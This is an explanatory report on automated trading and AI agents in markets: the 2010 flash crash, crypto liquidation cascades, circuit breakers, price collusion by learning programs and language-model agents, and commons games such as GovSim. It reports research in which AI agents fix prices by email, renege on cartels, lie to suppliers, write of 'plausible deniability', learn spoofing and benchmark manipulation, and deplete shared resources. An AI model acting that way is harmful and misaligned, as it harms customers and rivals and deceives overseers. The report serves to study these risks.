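| 1 | 900 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,606 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 900 | 3,686 | 5,862 |
| 12 | 900 | 5,280 | 13,038 |

The program follows the same rule in every row. Each contract it sells adds *h* trades, which lead it to sell another 0.09*h* contracts a minute later. If *h* is 5, that is 0.45 contracts, and sales soon level off. For any *h* below about 11, volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09*h*), which rises steeply as *h* nears that limit. Above the limit, each contract leads to more than one further sale, and the program sells faster and faster until it has sold everything.

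The choice of rule made a large difference to the speed of the sale. According to the official report, the same seller had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using people as well as programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May the sale took less than 20 minutes.

But this loop can't be the whole explanation. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 afterwards, roughly twice as fast, while prices were rising, so the number of willing buyers must have mattered more than the program's speed. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively it sold. The data company Nanex argued that it always posted offers and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the seller's own trading records, found that about half of its orders were a type that sells immediately at the best available price.

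### The fast traders behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues used the CFTC's audit trail, which shows the accounts behind every completed trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they had traded from 3 to 6 May. Accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but never held much counted as intermediaries. The study classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. It based both groups on trading in the three days before the crash, so an account stayed in its group regardless of how it traded on 6 May.

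| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number active each day, 3 to 5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading, 3 to 5 May | 34% | 10% |
| Share of trading, 6 May | 29% | 9% |
| Most contracts the group held at once | about 4,000 | 1,500 |

Fundamental buyers and sellers were accounts that mostly bought or mostly sold, as a pension fund might. More than 6,000 small traders each dealt in fewer than ten contracts a day and together made up less than 1 percent of trading. The study called everyone else opportunistic, including traders who profit when the prices of futures and shares diverge.

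While prices fell, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of the difference. Opportunistic traders took on most of it, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

High-frequency traders are good at acting just before the price moves. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 34 percent of all buying by traders who accepted a posted price, but 58 percent of such buying for the last 100 contracts available before the price rose. They did much the same when prices were about to fall. In both cases, they tended to use up liquidity just as it was running out.

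On 6 May they kept doing this. The study found no significant change in how their holdings moved with prices during the fall, while the pattern for ordinary market makers did change. This doesn't prove that the fast traders' behaviour stayed the same, because the fall lasted only 13 minutes and the records leave out orders that never led to a trade. A firm could have withdrawn most of its offers without the data directly showing it. The 2014 draft concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, while the published version avoids claims about cause.

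Still, the finding explains how a market can fail even when no fast trader does anything unusual. Selling a moment before a price drop cost slower traders a fraction of a tick on Monday 3 May, but on Thursday 6 May it helped empty an order book that was already thin. A firm that had tested its program on Monday's market would have found nothing wrong, like the developer who tests an email agent on a half-empty server.

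### How far the crash fits the subject

The seller and the fast traders operated on a large scale. The order was worth $4.1 billion, and about 15 accounts did a third of the trading. The crash might not have happened without the seller, but removing any one of the thousand shops would hardly have reduced the harm to their readers.

The stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls below a chosen level, is a better match. Many small investors use these orders to limit their losses. A single order does no harm, but a falling price can trigger thousands at once, and those sales push the price down further and trigger more. Stop-loss orders didn't start the crash, but they worsened it. The official report says that there were few buyers for many of these orders that afternoon, and that they drove some shares down even after the E-mini had begun to recover.

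There was also deliberate misconduct, although an analyst told WatersTechnology in 2010 that nobody had manipulated the market. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had been using a program to place large orders he meant to cancel, which is called spoofing. Large sell orders make it look as though many people want to sell, so others lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts the gains at $12.8 million or more over about five years. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and agreed to more than $38 million in penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to one year's home detention after cooperating extensively with prosecutors.

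*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined every change to the order book and found it highly unlikely that Sarao's price manipulation that day caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and orders like that had almost no effect on later prices. However, the paper couldn't rule out that some programs reacted to his orders. It found that the mutual fund's sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash.

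Menkveld and Yueshen emphasise a different weakness, the link between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that holds the same shares. Traders normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this link broke just before the crash, so a seller in one market could no longer reach buyers in the other. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* calls the evidence for this explanation "suggestive", and Yueshen says the true cause is still unknown.

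They estimate that the mutual fund company's own program lost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through poor prices, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the value of its order. Most of that money went to whoever bought the contracts cheaply and resold them minutes later. Exchanges also cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices, including those in Accenture shares at one cent. The 2014 draft suggests that such crashes shake confidence but probably do little to stop markets directing money to useful investments. The total harm was therefore much smaller than the fall in the value of shares.

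### Flash crashes since 2010

In April 2013, shares fell and recovered within minutes after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US government bonds had a "Flash Rally" in October 2014. *‘Flash Crash’* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) cites this rally as evidence that the 2010 crash was not a one-off. The British pound had a flash crash in October 2016. Automated trading was widespread in all these markets, but language-model agents didn't exist yet.

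The October 2025 cryptocurrency crash involved far more small traders. Someone with $1,000 can borrow $9,000 on an exchange and bet $10,000 on Bitcoin. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange's software sells automatically before that happens. This forced sale, called a liquidation, protects the exchange but pushes the price towards the level that triggers the next one. If every dollar of forced sales leads to another 80 cents' worth, an initial $1 billion grows to a total of $5 billion.

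On 10 October 2025, the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of bets within 24 hours. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* reports $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70 percent of it in 40 minutes. These totals include borrowed money, so the traders lost much less. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* found that the amount of Bitcoin on offer near the current price fell by more than 90 percent on major exchanges.

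SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts, an average of about $12,000 each if the higher total is right. This is close to a crowd of small participants, but betting ten times one's own money is not mild profit-seeking.

Traders who had bet correctly could lose out too. When a losing bet can't be sold for enough to repay the loan, some exchanges close other traders' winning bets to cover the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions this way across 75 coins that day. Someone who owned coins and had bet on a fall as protection could lose that protection during the crash.

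*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the chain as subcritical, meaning each forced sale led to less than one more on average. Such a chain dies out unless new shocks keep feeding it, but it can still multiply the original damage. These cascades are difficult to predict. Some systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a breaking point. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) looked for this and other warning signs in prices before seven crypto crashes. It found this slowing recovery before five of them, but not before the crashes of February and October 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news.

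People still dispute the cause of the October crash. The main proposed causes are borrowing, thin order books and a possible attack, not AI agents. In 2026, officials warned that such agents could cause crashes. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reports deputy governor Sarah Breeden's concern that trading agents could make prices swing more if they react in unison. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), a German news report, describes a similar warning about herding from Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund. Neither warning was about a crash that had already happened, though the road experiment shows that copies of one model can crowd together.

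### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. The E-mini's version stops a chain of automatic orders from moving the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders but cannot trade. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. The pause gives slower buyers time to notice that prices are low and stops fast traders from passing contracts to one another.

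The price started to recover almost as soon as the five-second pause ended. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommend more use of short pauses, rather than taxes or limits on fast trading. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of SPY trades arrived later and later, so traders saw old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark these trades as late, and the recovery began right afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were current. The pause and the late marks came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and the recovery may have needed both.

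The pause applied only to the E-mini, and Accenture's fall to one cent came more than three minutes later. In June 2010, US regulators began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders found it hard to value funds that held baskets of shares when some of those shares weren't trading.

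A circuit breaker can also encourage the selling it is supposed to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when a major share index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day when it moved 7 percent. Once the index had fallen 5 percent, anyone who needed to sell that day had a reason to hurry before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. The rule may have failed because its two limits were so close together, or because investors already wanted to sell. Short pauses that end with an auction create less pressure to sell early, since a seller only has to wait a few seconds or minutes.

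### Lower costs on ordinary days

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence that automated trading usually makes markets work better. A 2011 study by Terrence Hendershott and colleagues found that automated trading narrowed spreads and made posted prices more informative. The New York Stock Exchange switched to automatic price updates gradually in 2003, so the study could compare shares that had switched with shares that hadn't. Later research found that fast traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which helps keep prices accurate. However, firms spend heavily on being microseconds faster than their rivals, and investors bear some of the cost.

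A small saving per trade adds up quickly. In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 2.4 million E-minis a day. If automation had narrowed the spread from two ticks to one, anyone who accepted a posted price would have saved half a tick, or $6.25 per contract. If outside investors accepted the posted price in half the trades, they would have saved about $7.5 million a day. Their savings over just over six weeks would exceed the higher estimate of what the mutual fund company lost on 6 May. Much of the saving would have been a transfer from the market makers who used to earn the wider spread, but cheaper trading also lets people make worthwhile trades that would otherwise cost too much.

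## Price-fixing, undercutting and market manipulation without a plan

Spreads stay narrow only while market makers compete on price. Each of them wins trades by offering a slightly better price, but they would all earn more if none did. Shops and petrol stations are in the same position. The law forbids sellers to agree on high prices, but pricing programs that never communicate can reach high prices by trial and error. They can also undercut one another until most of the sellers are bankrupt.

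### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two shops sell the same phone charger, which costs them $1. Together they sell 100 a day, and customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper. If both charge $2, each sells 50 and earns $50 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $1.90 gets all 100 sales and earns $90. But suppose the other shop drops to $1.20 the next day and the first shop has to match it. The price war lasts five days, with each shop earning $10 a day, before both return to $2. The shop that first cut its price has then earned $140 over six days, when it would have earned $300 by leaving the price alone.

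A price cut is profitable if the other shop is slow to notice. With a ten-day delay, the first shop earns $950 over 15 days instead of $750. Programs that check prices every few minutes remove that delay, so undercutting becomes less attractive.

The number of sellers also matters. The table assumes that sellers share the 100 sales equally when their prices match and respond to a price cut as the two shops do.

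| Sellers | Six days' earnings without a cut | Six days' earnings for a seller that cuts first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $300 | $140 |
| 5 | $120 | $110 |
| 6 | $100 | $107 |
| 10 | $60 | $100 |

With six or more sellers, a seller profits by undercutting the others, although a longer price war would deter more sellers from doing so. Tacit collusion is therefore mainly a danger when a few sellers compete repeatedly, unlike the flood of email, which comes from a thousand shops.

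When a charger sells for $2 instead of $1.20, most of the extra 80 cents that customers pay is a transfer to the shops. The loss to society comes from people who would have paid $1.50 for a charger and now go without one, although it costs only $1 to supply.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this kind of restraint. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much each price will eventually earn, given everyone's recent prices. Each program usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another. After hundreds of thousands of rounds in a simulated market, the programs charged more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and both then gradually raised their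 prices again.

The programs captured about 85 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. They can collude even when they can't see what their rivals do. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that in that case price wars broke out after a drop in demand as well as after a rival's move, since either could explain a low market price.

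The best-known evidence from a real market, which Hadfield and Koh also cite, comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station changed its prices. Profit margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. A 2020 draft of the study put that rise at 28 percent. The rise took about a year to appear, which is consistent with gradual learning. But nobody outside the companies could inspect the software, so the study can't show that the programs were punishing each other's price cuts.

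### Language models told to make a profit

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the notes it had written to itself, along with the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation or say that the competitor was a program.

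Both instructions tested led to prices above the competitive level. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the two firms earned close to monopoly profits. The second included the fact that a seller who charges less than its competitor will usually sell more, and prices were lower. When asked, agents given the first instruction already knew that undercutting usually increases sales, so the second seems to have drawn agents' attention to this fact rather than taught it to them.

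To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by an average of about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Worry about price wars therefore raises prices, but only slightly, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2, a much later model.

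Small differences in products soften competition in that market, because some customers stay with the more expensive seller. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher test in which products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning methods ended up pricing near cost, but two copies of one common method kept prices close to the maximum allowed.

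Language models could keep prices high or compete them down, depending on how the researchers connected them to the market. Agents that saw their rival's full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and chose, every 25 rounds, how likely they were to charge each possible price. When two of these competed, their prices moved towards cost. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost. Predicting a seller's prices would therefore require knowing more than its model and instructions.

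Sellers can divide up a market as well as coordinate prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models sold several products and, without communicating, came to specialise in different ones.

### Cartels by email in Vending-Bench Arena

In other experiments, agents can talk to one another, and some openly fix prices. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores it on its bank balance after a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. The models can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

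In early 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in which the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

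An agreement among such agents may not last long. Reece (2026) quotes a July report of a game in which the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then sold at $2.14. Its profit per bottle fell from 65 cents to 64, but if three machines had been sharing sales equally, capturing all the sales would have nearly tripled its earnings. Sizov (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that a rival's water sales fell to zero overnight. When that rival matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it for breaking the agreement.

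Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models in the newest test, held in September, took part in collusion. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected it about thirty times, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without colluding. Findings about a model's willingness to collude can evidently go out of date within months.

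These agents don't fit the definition of mild profit-seekers well. They were told that only their final balance counted, and several of them lied to suppliers. Some knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to misbehave. Still, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports a similar pattern in an auction, where models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on prices, although nobody had told them to.

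### Five firms that undercut one another

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, found the opposite problem. In their simulation, five firms run by language models sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 for each unit and $2 a day in overheads, and decides every day what to charge and how much stock to buy. About 30 customers arrive on an average day. In the standard version, each customer compares three firms chosen at random and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market for good.

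| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end, compared with unit cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 times |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 times |

The Gemini firms cut their prices below their cost of $1 per unit and lost money on every sale. Customers benefited until most of the firms had failed, and then a survivor could charge more than three times its cost. Much the same happened with the GPT firms. The Sonnet firms settled on steady prices and all survived, although they never communicated or received special instructions. Since the rules were the same for all three models, the difference must come from how the models set prices.

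A firm could fail even if it charged a little more than the $1 it paid for each unit. If the five firms split 30 sales a day equally, each sells six units and needs to charge about $1.33 to cover both its stock and its $2 of daily overheads. At $1.10, it would take in only 60 cents more than the stock cost and lose $1.40 that day.

Comparing more prices helps a single customer, but when every customer did so, the five firms were more likely to collapse. If customers compare all five, the cheapest firm gets every sale and the others still have to pay their overheads. A firm gains nothing by undercutting the others if each customer looks at only one.

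Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by turning some firms into "stabilising firms". They instructed these firms to keep prices above cost including overheads, not to follow competitors down, and to buy only the stock they expected to sell. The stabilising firms also reviewed their own most successful days before deciding. When there were three stabilising firms and each customer saw only one firm, between 13 and 20 percent of firms failed. When customers compared three firms, the failure rate with Gemini fell to 7 percent only when all five firms were stabilising firms. When customers compared all five, more than 65 percent failed with every model, even though all were stabilising firms. Perhaps firms that kept their price slightly above the cheapest one sold almost nothing and slowly ran out of money.

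The instructions didn't always help. When customers compared three firms, more than 80 percent of the GPT 5.4 firms failed if three of the five were stabilising, compared with 67 percent if none were. Each version had only three runs, or 15 firms in total, so two or three extra failures could explain the difference.

Training had a larger effect. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for keeping simulated markets healthy. At first every firm was a stabilising firm, but as results improved, the researchers replaced some with ordinary, untrained competitors. None of these competitors survived at the start of training. By the end, 68 percent did, because the trained firms no longer joined in the undercutting. The average price settled near $2.

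The markets behind that result lasted 32 days, and the competitors in them couldn't learn. Karten and colleagues' market health score counts survival, steady prices and profit, but not what customers pay. A price of $2 is well above the $1.33 that covers a firm's costs, so firms that score well for stability could still be charging customers too much.

The simulation also makes bankruptcy unusually easy because a tax takes 5 percent of each firm's cash every day. A firm with $500 and no sales would fail after about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. No new firm can enter, so the survivor of a price war keeps its monopoly until the year ends. The failure rates are therefore poor forecasts for real shops, but comparing them across the three models is still useful because all three faced the same tax.

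A second experiment in the same study covers a different problem, a Sybil attack, in which a single swindler sells bad used cars under many identities.

Several differences could explain why these firms undercut one another while those in Fish and colleagues' study kept prices high. This market has five sellers instead of two, their products are identical, and each firm sees only the last three days of its own results. A firm with such a short record can hardly notice that every price cut last month led to a price war. This explanation is only a guess, because nobody has varied these conditions one at a time across both set-ups.

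### Trading programs that hold back or mislead

Traders can also gain from mutual restraint. Suppose a few speculators have discovered that a share is worth more than its price. Heavy buying by all of them would raise the price quickly and leave little profit, so they earn more as a group if each buys gradually and the price stays low for longer. Other investors lose because they sell to the speculators for less than the shares are worth.

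Hadfield and Koh describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which Q-learning programs came to trade cautiously in this way without communicating. One explanation, which doesn't involve threats, is that bad luck can put programs off bold trading permanently. Suppose bold trading either gains $13 or loses $7, with equal probability, while cautious trading always gains $2. Bold trading is better, since it earns $3 on average. But a program whose first bold trade loses $7 may switch to caution and never learn this. A program whose first bold trade gains $13 will try again, so it can correct its overestimate. If bad luck makes every program cautious, they all profit as if they had agreed to hold back.

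Abada and Lambin similarly suggest that pricing programs keep prices high because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to try more prices brings prices closer to the competitive level. This may help prevent the problem, but it makes no difference to a customer whether high prices come from punishment or from a failure to learn.

Some trading programs learn to mislead other traders. In a simulated stock market, David Byrd found in 2022 that a program rewarded only for profit learned on its own to spoof, filling the order book with misleading orders because this earned more than honest trading. When Byrd added a penalty for behaviour that resembled spoofing, the program stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it earned less.

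Megan Shearer and colleagues reported a comparable result in 2023 for a benchmark, an official average price that determines who owes what under other contracts. Their program held an investment whose value depended on the benchmark. It learned to shift the average by making trades that lost money, because its investment gained more than the trades lost, at the expense of whoever held the opposite investment.

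In both simulations, one program was enough to cause the harm. A mildly profit-seeking trader would usually be too small to shift a benchmark alone. Thousands of copies with similar investments might push it in the same direction, but neither simulation tested this.

### Agreement and intent in the law

Competition law mostly deals with agreements. The main US law against price-fixing requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and European Union law requires an agreement or another form of deliberate coordination between firms. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". This rule has a practical basis, because a shop that watches its competitor's prices and responds to them is behaving normally, and a court could hardly order it to ignore them.

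The firms in the GPT-4 experiments would therefore probably have broken no law. Each owner asked for profit, and the agents exchanged only public prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for such results because of its legal meaning. The vending-machine cartels are easier to handle legally, since the emails contain offers and acceptances that would be strong evidence if employees had written them. Courts have had few chances to decide when a program's acceptance counts as its owner's.

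Recent legal action has focused on competitors who use the same software. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommended rents to competing landlords, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would limit the use of landlords' private data. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing software that competitors share, but a case under it still requires an agreement or coercion. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* points out that language-model agents could coordinate through language instead of shared data. If two sellers' agents read each other's websites, they may not need to exchange messages or share data to coordinate.

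Laws against market manipulation raise a similar problem with intent. US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order. That definition fitted the London trader Navinder Sarao, but it fits badly if a trader only asked a program to make a profit and the program learned to place misleading orders. The European Union's rules depend more on effects. They forbid orders that are likely to give a misleading impression of supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent, although the most serious criminal cases do require it. A rule based on effects could also catch honest traders, who cancel orders all the time as prices change, so the EU rules allow a defence for traders who have legitimate reasons and follow accepted practice.

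A language model's written reasoning sometimes offers evidence of intent, as when Fable 5 wrote that a price agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". But Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that the one whose explanations best matched how it set prices still charged more than the competitive price. An investigator could therefore find no plan to collude even in an accurate explanation.

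### Small markets, slow learning and new competitors

Critics have good reasons to doubt that these experiments predict what will happen in shops. Most have two to five sellers, who never change and usually sell one product each. Older learning methods are also too slow to be practical. In the tests by Bichler and colleagues, markets in which neither program learned from its rival's prices typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle, or 68 years at one price change an hour. Speed is a weaker objection to language models, which reached high prices within 300 rounds.

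Real sellers also differ from one another more than simulated ones do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. In the charger example, a shop that must pay its rent tomorrow may prefer $90 today to $300 over six days. The firms in most earlier studies were nearly identical, so those studies probably overstate how easy it is to keep prices high.

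There is also some evidence from real businesses other than petrol stations. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. But the software may have helped those firms charge more to customers who were willing to pay more, which doesn't require coordination with competitors.

New competitors may be the greatest obstacle to high prices. If two shops charge $2 for a charger that costs them $1, a third can offer it for $1.80 and still make a good profit. Opening a petrol station takes land, tanks and permits, so drivers may wait years for a cheaper one. But a seller that needs little more than a copied program and a supplier can start within days. If enough of them do, the greater danger may be that they undercut one another until hardly any can cover their overheads.

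## Restraint built into agents, and what competition does to it

A seller that refuses to undercut its rivals may lose its customers to them. In Agent Bazaar, telling firms to keep prices steady worked best when every firm had the same instruction. Software agents are easier to coordinate this way than people, because a developer who changes one model changes every agent that runs on it. If that model learned to consider what happens when all its copies act alike, thousands of agents might hold back together without any agreement among them.

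### One message, or a rule for every copy

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to email an academic who studies AI minds. One email takes up five seconds of the academic's time, so the agent sends it. But if 40 copies of the same model reason the same way, the academic gets 40 emails. To judge the policy as well as the single action, the agent would ask what happens if every copy in its position follows that policy. The best policy may involve chance. If each of the 40 copies writes with a probability of 1 in 40, the academic gets one email on average, although there is a 36 percent chance that none arrives.

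Philosophers call this kind of test ("What if everybody did that?") universalisation. The answer is usually hypothetical for a person, whose restraint doesn't restrain strangers, but it is closer to a forecast for copies of one model, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of the others. The test also goes further than limiting how hard each agent searches for profit, because the right answer depends on how many agents there are.

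In the inbox with nine senders, those who think only of their own emails each send 10 a day and earn 2 cents. If all nine are copies, and each assumes that the others will choose whatever it chooses, each sends about 5.6 and earns 5.6 cents. But if only three reason this way, the other six respond by sending about 12 each. The three then earn 1.3 cents each and the six earn 2.8 cents each, and the inbox receives 88 emails a day instead of 90. Senders who hold back earn more than the original 2 cents only if at least seven of the nine do so.

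The question also works only if "everybody" includes the people harmed. If the thousand shops consider only themselves when they ask what happens if they all send their offers, they will find that each shop earns $9.50 a day. The rule will look harmless because they haven't counted the readers' time.

Some developers already ask their models to think in roughly this way. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response for the whole group. It also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, asks agents to limit side effects, but this mainly concerns effects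 that the user or developer didn't intend, so it may not cover a stranger's lost five seconds. Neither document sets a limit on emails, and an agent usually can't see how many copies are considering the same address.

### Fishing, grazing and pollution

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an influential test of such restraint. In its fishing game, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and can talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, it never recovers.

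The five can therefore catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If each catches 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is too little for another 60-ton catch. The grazing and pollution games use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

Even a selfish agent has good reason to hold back, because taking 10 tons a month gives it 120 tons over a year, while emptying the lake in the first month gives each agent only 20. Most models of the time still emptied the lake.

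| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 7% |
| Eight others in the main results | 0% |

Each figure comes from 15 runs, five of each game. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer.

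The sentence also gave the agents the largest safe catch, which many of them couldn't work out, so the gain may owe as much to having that number as to moral reasoning. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, without a group to consult, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 percent of the time. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tried universalisation in a different task, in which models judged other people's behaviour. Each model was told to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone followed its rule for judging, and the effect varied by model.

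The fishing agents also had help that email agents lack. They knew there were five of them, saw what the others took and could discuss it. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, overuse rose by 22 percent.

### What newer models do

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishing game on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings can't cover that. When fish were plentiful, at least one agent survived all twelve rounds in 72.5 percent of the 40 runs. That share fell to 20 percent when the lake's capacity gradually shrank by a third or more.

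Letting the agents write and vote on binding laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful. The share of runs that finished without any agent starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent, although the difference could be due to chance, given how many comparisons Rehm made. In the scarcest version, laws raised that share only from zero to 2.5 percent.

Scarcity had a similar effect in *Draining the Energy Commons*, where four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model draw electricity from a shared reserve. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, but overdrew it when demand was higher. In the scarcer of the two settings with higher demand, early requests averaged 1.21 times the refill rate. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, not simply selfish. The researchers calculated that users who cared only about their own supply would have kept the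 reserve going if they had given enough weight to later rounds.

Having agents predict what the others will do can make a shared resource run out sooner. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B through the three GovSim games without letting them talk. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted an average of about 3 rounds out of 12. With three methods that had each agent predict what the others would do, the averages ranged from 2 rounds to 6. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take from the resource before they do.

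A prompt that asked each agent what kind of task the group faced worked better. If anything one agent took was lost to the rest, the agents were told to divide the resource and each take the part that matched its label, from A0 to A4. Under this prompt the resource lasted about 10 rounds and the total harvest rose from 155 units to 400. This is close to judging a policy, since all five agents work out the same division and keep to it. But the prompt told them to think as a team, and each had a known place among five. An agent that writes to strangers has no label showing which part of their attention it may use.

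Some restraint may be more like a habit than a judgement. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, a disaster may wipe out everything the players have left. To split the target equally, each player must give 20 units, half of what they start with, so reaching it is worthwhile for the group only if the disaster is more than 50 percent likely.

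Four of the five models paid about an equal share whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, which helped nobody. When the prompt added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk. A habit of taking an equal share is useful when the share is obvious, as in the fishing game, but one sentence from an owner who wants more profit may weaken it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in games of this type, so more reasoning is not a reliable fix either.

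### One agent that doesn't hold back

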